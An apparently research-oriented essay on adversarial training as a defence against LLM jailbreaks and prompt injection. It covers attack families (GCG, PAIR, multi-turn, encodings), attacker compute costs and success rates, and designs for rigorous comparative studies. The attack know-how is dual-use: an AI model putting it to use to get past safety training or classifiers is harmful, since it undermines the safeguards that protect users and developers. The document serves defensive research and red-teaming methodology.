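OpenAI says that it trained GPT-5.6 to resist jailbreaks, but doesn't say which attacks it used in training or whether a program generated new ones against the model as it changed. In August 2026, OpenAI added a note about GPT-Red, an attacking model that it trains by self-play reinforcement learning and that is strongest at prompt injection. Self-play usually means that an attacker and a defender improve against each other, which would make it closely related to adversarial training. However, in the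 note OpenAI presents GPT-Red as a way to find and measure weaknesses, and doesn't say whether it trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks.

Anthropic has disclosed more, but the details concern its classifiers. Sharma and colleagues add translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques to the training examples, and have a language model invent further attacks from descriptions of existing ones. They withhold some details for security reasons. As they describe it, training has no inner loop like those in R2D2 or CAT to search for attacks against the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, as future work, training the protected model itself to resist attempts to disguise its answers.

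OpenAI publishes jailbreak scores for the model without its other safeguards, and by that measure GPT-5.6 Sol is about as robust as GPT-5.5. But the two models differ in much more than their safety training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

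## What would further studies of adversarial-training defences need?

To isolate the effect of adversarial training, researchers need to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they received it, then attack both equally hard. Such comparisons are rare, and most published ones test too few requests to distinguish a good defence from a slightly better one. Five studies could answer most of the open questions, provided each tests enough requests.

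### How many requests are enough?

Suppose attacks succeed on 5% of requests with one defence and 10% with another. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. With $p_1 = 0.05$, $p_2 = 0.10$ and $\bar p$ for their average, each defence has to face this many requests:

$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 435$$

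The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms in either direction, and the 0.842 from the 80% power. HarmBench's 400 text behaviours give slightly less power, about 77%. JailbreakBench's 100 give about 27%, so a study of that size would usually miss the difference. Five-point differences are harder to detect between weak defences, where telling 45% from 50% takes about 1,565 requests per defence.

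The formula assumes that each defence faces its own set of requests. Testing both on the same requests usually helps, because some requests are easier to jailbreak than others, and a shared set removes that source of luck. Only the requests on which one defence holds and the other fails then count as evidence. If $\psi$ is the share of such requests and $d$ is the difference in ASR, the number needed is

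$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.842\sqrt{\psi - d^2}\big)^2}{d^2}$$

The saving depends on how far the two defences fail on the same requests.

| Both defences fail | Only the weaker fails | Only the stronger fails | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (failures unrelated) | 9.5% | 4.5% | 438 |
| 3% | 7% | 2% | 281 |
| 4% | 6% | 1% | 218 |
| 5% (maximum overlap) | 5% | 0% | 155 |

HarmBench is therefore large enough if the failures overlap even moderately. A pilot study can estimate the overlap before the full study begins.

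Repeating an attack with different random seeds is no substitute for testing more requests. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues ran every attack ten times on 200 HarmBench requests in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), and report margins of error as narrow as two points either way for an attack success rate of 50%. The repeats average out chance variation in the attack but not in the choice of requests, which could add a margin of error of up to seven points either way with 200 requests.

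A study of a training method also needs several training runs. Testing one trained model on 1,000 requests measures that model precisely, but another run of the same method may produce a model that behaves differently, as MixAT's runs did on harmless requests.

### Would a stronger inner attacker make a better prefix?

PAT and RPO train their defensive texts against attackers with small budgets. Their poor results against adaptive attackers could be due to training against such weak attackers or to a limit on how much protection a short text can give.

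To find out, a researcher could keep the model and the prefix's length and position fixed, and raise the inner attacker's budget in fourfold steps. Three steps would take PAT's attacker from 51,200 trial strings to about 3.3 million. The researcher would then run a new attack on each finished prefix, with a budget well above any used in training, and would also need to measure over-refusal at each step.

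If the ASR is still falling at the largest budget, the published prefixes were undertrained. If it levels off while attacks still often succeed, either the search failed to find a good text or no good text of that length exists. Training a soft prompt of the same length in the same position would help distinguish these explanations, because it avoids the search over real tokens. If the soft prompt does much better, the problem is the restriction to real tokens or the search over them. If it levels off at the same ASR, the developer probably has to change the weights.

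Researchers have begun similar work on prompt injection. According to Chen and colleagues, a method called AEGIS optimises defensive prompts against strong adaptive injections.

### Is it better to use a prefix, adversarial training or both?

A further study would compare four versions of one model: one with no defence, one with a prefix, one with adversarial training and one with both. The undefended version should get as much safety training as the adversarially trained one, but without attacks. Otherwise, the extra examples of refusal could explain part of any improvement.

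Giving each defence the same computing budget is harder than it sounds. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues used the same number of weight updates for all the models they trained, and tuned the settings on the older method, CAT, before applying them to their own, DAT. That is fairer than most comparisons, but DAT also has to generate and filter its training prompts, and the number of updates doesn't reflect that work. A full count would include generating attacks, tuning and failed runs, as well as the computation needed to use the defence, since a prefix adds tokens to every prompt the deployed model processes.

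The versions also have to refuse harmless requests equally often. On Llama 3, Obidov and colleagues found an average ASR of 5.7% with PAT and 2.6% with RPO, but the model answered 75.8% of alarming-sounding harmless requests with PAT and 70.6% with RPO. RPO's lower ASR may mean that it is a better defence, or only that it makes the model refuse more requests of any kind.

A researcher can adjust the strictness of most defences. PAT has a weight for usefulness, and after adversarial training the developer can scale the added LoRA weights up or down. RPO would need an extra term in its loss. The researcher could tune each defence until the model answers, say, 90% of harmless requests, and then compare attack success rates. XSTest's 250 harmless requests are too few for close matching, because the margin of error at that level is almost four percentage points either way. With 1,000 requests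 it is about two. The requests used for tuning should not appear in the final measurement.

The version with both defences is the most informative. Suppose attacks succeed on every request with no defence, on 50% with the prefix alone and on 20% with adversarial training alone. If the two defences fail independently, attacks will succeed on 10% of requests with both. A result near 20% would mean the prefix adds nothing to adversarial training. A result above 20% is also possible, because the prefix changes the context in which the model learned to refuse. The attacker must be able to optimise against both defences together, or the test will overstate how well the combination works.

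Four versions allow six comparisons. If none of the versions really differed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26%. The researcher should therefore name one main comparison in advance, preferably between adversarial training with the prefix and without it.

### Leaving one family of attacks out

Nasr and colleagues credit adversarial training with meaningful robustness only against the kinds of attack that its inner loop searches. Testing for broader robustness therefore requires other kinds of attack.

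An attack can be new to a model without being very different from those it was trained on. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained text classifiers against GCG strings at the end of the input, then tested them using the same attack algorithm with the string in other positions. When the string came 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the start, no model reliably resisted the attack, though they ran that test only once because of its cost.

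For a chatbot, the study could use six families of attack:

- optimised strings of tokens
- requests that a language model has reworded
- translations and encodings
- conversations that build up to the request over several turns
- prompts generated by a diffusion model
- jailbreaks written by people

The researcher would train one version of the model on all six attack families and six more versions that each leave out one family, with extra examples from the other families to keep the amount of training equal. The researcher would then compare each family's attack success rate (ASR) on the model trained on it with its ASR on the model that wasn't. A small gap for most families would be good evidence that the model has learned something general about refusing. A large gap for every family would mean that developers have to retrain for each new kind of attack.

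With three training runs per version, this takes 21 models. Training them would cost $231 at MixAT's estimated $11 a run. Chen and colleagues used a much stronger inner attacker and needed 18 hours on 16 H200 processors to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Training 21 models that way would take about 6,000 processor-hours.

The omitted family must not be a near copy of one that remains. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues used a sentence-comparison model to convert attack prompts into vectors and measured how similar the prompts from different methods were. The same check would be useful, but it compares the text of the prompts, not how the attacks work, so the researcher would still have to compare the methods.

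When an attack takes place over a conversation, each answer can look harmless while the whole conversation gives the attacker what they wanted, so the judge has to read all of it. The attack budget should count every message, including those in conversations that the attacker abandoned.

Tests with people need a different sample-size calculation. Suppose 40 people make 50 attempts each. Attempts by one person resemble each other, so the 2,000 attempts contain less information than 2,000 independent ones. If the correlation between one person's attempts is 0.1, the effective number is

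$$\frac{2{,}000}{1 + (50-1)\times 0.1} \approx 340$$

Recruiting more people is better than asking each person for more attempts. The organiser should also assign people to models at random, without telling them which version they have. The organiser can still give them a full description of the defence they may face.

### How does the attacker's cost grow with the defender's?

Howe and colleagues have made the most thorough measurements of this so far. They used classifiers because a wrong label is an unambiguous success for the attacker and even very small models can do the tasks. Their main family of models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples from the pool and ordinary data. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several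 tasks from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

Attackers also gained steadily from more computation. In spam detection, an attack that used 0.0001% of the model's pretraining computation succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of that computation, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Howe and colleagues then worked out how much computation $A$ an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate when the defender has spent $D$ on adversarial training. The trend is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, which corresponds to

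$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

Howe and colleagues found $s$ below 1 at every model size, so doubling both sides' compute favours the attacker. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, the defender would need four times as much compute to double the amount the attacker needs. The line shifted in the defender's favour as models grew, and they suggest that attacking could eventually take more compute than defending. That suggestion is extrapolated from classifiers, as they did not adversarially train any model that writes answers.

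Adversarial training can still be a good investment when $s$ is below 1, because the developer pays for it once and an attacker may pay for every jailbreak. With $s = 0.5$, raising the training budget from $100 to $10,000 multiplies the attacker's cost per jailbreak by ten, say from $1 to $10. The developer's extra $9,900 then costs attackers an extra $90,000 if they need 10,000 separate jailbreaks, but only $9 if one universal jailbreak is enough.

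Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation attacks on chatbots use. They estimate the operations in one run of a model as twice its number of parameters times the number of tokens, and add up the operations an attack uses before it succeeds on half the requests. Their closest test to adversarial training compares Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a version trained by reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. The JailBroken attack applies one of eight fixed disguises. Figures are in trillions of operations.

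| Attack | ASR, original (%) | ASR, safety-trained (%) | Cost to reach 50%, original | Cost to reach 50%, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36 | 67 | Not reached | 189.0 |
| PAIR | 98 | 75 | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| JailBroken | 86 | 83 | 21.2 | 24.5 |

The extra training made the two attacks in ordinary language somewhat harder to carry out, but it made GCG easier. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the training contained no strings like GCG's. That explains why it wouldn't help against GCG, but not why it would make GCG easier. Each attack had at most ten steps, whereas GCG normally runs for 500, so the ranking of the attacks could change with a realistic number of steps.

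The cost figures need care in other ways:

- GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on one with 0.5 billion. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step costs far more even if the model is no harder to break. A study should report the number of steps as well.
- An attacker can avoid that expense by searching on a small model. Strings optimised on the 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B.
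- The absolute figures look too low. By Ehghaghi and colleagues' own formula, a single call to their judge takes about 29 trillion operations, more than the total they report for several successful attacks.

Averages over successful attacks leave out the money spent on failures. Chen and colleagues report that with their defence, SecPO, the average successful prompt injection cost $34.90 instead of $5.92 and took 227 queries instead of 109. In the same test, the number of scenarios in which the attack worked fell from about 64 to 7 out of 80. If every failed search used its full 800 queries, the attacker needed about 300 queries per success without SecPO and 8,600 with it. That is more than a 25-fold increase, compared with about twofold in the reported averages.

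A better study would train copies of a chatbot with between zero and several thousand inner-loop steps, then attack each copy with increasing effort until more effort stops helping. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues varied the number of inner-loop steps but plotted robustness against over-refusal, not against the attacker's effort. The most useful plot would show training compute against the effort needed for the easiest successful attack of any kind. If that effort stays the same while GCG becomes harder, attackers can switch methods, and the developer should use the compute to train against other attacks.

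### Do the results hold for reasoning models?

Most tests of defensive prefixes used models from 2023, and the newest model in Obidov and colleagues' comparison is Llama 3, from 2024. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Nobody appears to have published a test of PAT or RPO on such a model.

PAT and RPO would first need changes to work on reasoning models. Both train their text to make a refusal probable from the first token, but a reasoning model's first tokens belong to its reasoning. The program would have to generate the reasoning and measure the probability of a refusal after it. If a prompt has 100 tokens and the reasoning has 1,000, testing one candidate takes about 11 times as much computation for both the attacker and the developer.

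Reasoning may itself be a defence. Howe and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI suggesting that more computation at answer time can reliably improve robustness. Chen and colleagues' results on prompt injection are less encouraging. Injections from AgentDojo succeeded against the undefended Qwen3.6 in 26.9% of cases with reasoning off and 26.7% with it on. On DTaP-Bench, a harder set of agent tasks, the figures were 50.8% and 52.4%. Neither set of injections adapts to the model. Chen and colleagues also tested SecOPD, a defence designed for reasoning models, but switched reasoning off for both adaptive attacks.

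The deciding study would test an open reasoning model with no reasoning, short reasoning and long reasoning, combining each setting with the four versions from the comparison of prefixes and adversarial training. The attacker would optimise separately against each combination. If long reasoning closes the gap between the defended and undefended versions, adversarial training may not be worth adding. If the gap stays the same, a developer has reason to use both long reasoning and adversarial training.

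Unlike adversarial training, reasoning requires extra computation each time the model answers. An extra 1,000 tokens on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 54 trillion operations per answer, even when the question is harmless. Outside researchers could add a prefix to a closed reasoning model, but only the company that owns the weights can run the full comparison.

### Outside attackers and rules fixed in advance

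People who design a defence have little reason to spend months trying to break it. A convincing study would use an outside team that is paid for successful attacks and free to publish the result, whatever it is.

The plan should fix the main comparison, the requests, the judge, the attackers' budget and the stopping point before testing starts. A researcher who checks the results five times as the data come in, and stops as soon as a test shows a difference at the 5% level, has about a 14% chance of finding a difference when none exists. Researchers who plan interim checks can use stricter thresholds, but they have to choose them beforehand.

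Fixed rules could also restrict the attackers too much, since a good adaptive attacker changes methods when one fails. The plan can avoid this by limiting money and time while leaving the choice of method open. The attackers would develop their attack on one set of requests, then freeze the procedure and run it on another. The frozen procedure can still optimise a new prompt for each request. If the ASR was still rising when the money ran out, the study should report this, because the final figure then understates what an attacker with more money could achieve.

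Large attack budgets also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If an attack stops at the first answer the judge flags as harmful, and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of answers, 800 failed attempts will produce at least one false success 55% of the time. Chen and colleagues used a rule that required nine unanimous verdicts. They checked it by hand on 1,024 outputs and found no errors, whereas the benchmark's own word-matching rule gave 67 false successes. In jailbreak studies, people should check by hand every success that affects the main result.

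### What should researchers release?

Releasing the model and code lets others run attacks the designers didn't think of. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues released both, and Obidov and colleagues released their code. Chen and colleagues went further by releasing defended models together with undefended counterparts, which allows the clean comparison all five studies need.

They also released their training attacks. When they replaced SecOPD's original training set with these attacks, the success rate of an adaptive search fell from 86.7% to 34.4%, and that of an attacker trained by reinforcement learning fell from 9.0% to 0.4%. Developers who lack the resources to run an inner loop could therefore get some of its benefit by training on attacks that others have released.

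Nasr and colleagues accept that others could misuse their attack methods, but argue that keeping them secret would be more dangerous because developers would keep deploying defences that only look robust. They described the methods without releasing the code, so Chen and colleagues had to rebuild the search attack. The rebuilt version is public and can test 80 scenarios with up to 800 attempts each for under $200, which most university groups and many attackers can afford.

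The case against release is stronger for jailbreaks than for prompt injections. An injection in a training set can be a harmless request, such as the one for an anagram of "fire" in Chen and colleagues' examples. A set of working jailbreaks for weapons questions would directly help someone who wants the answers, at least until companies fix the weaknesses. Public test data also loses its value once developers train on it, as Circuit Breakers did with XSTest.

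Chen and colleagues want leading models to refuse to write attacks, so that defenders with special access have an advantage. They found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still help. As long as capable models will write attacks for anyone, withholding attack data slows attackers less than it slows researchers with little money.

A sensible compromise would be to publish the code, the models and any attacks with harmless targets, and to share working jailbreaks on dangerous subjects only with vetted researchers, after the affected companies have had time to respond. One family of test attacks should stay private so that nobody can train on it. Researchers can also publish whether each attack succeeded on each numbered request, without the attack text or the answer. This would give attackers very little and let others compare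 new and old defences on the same requests.
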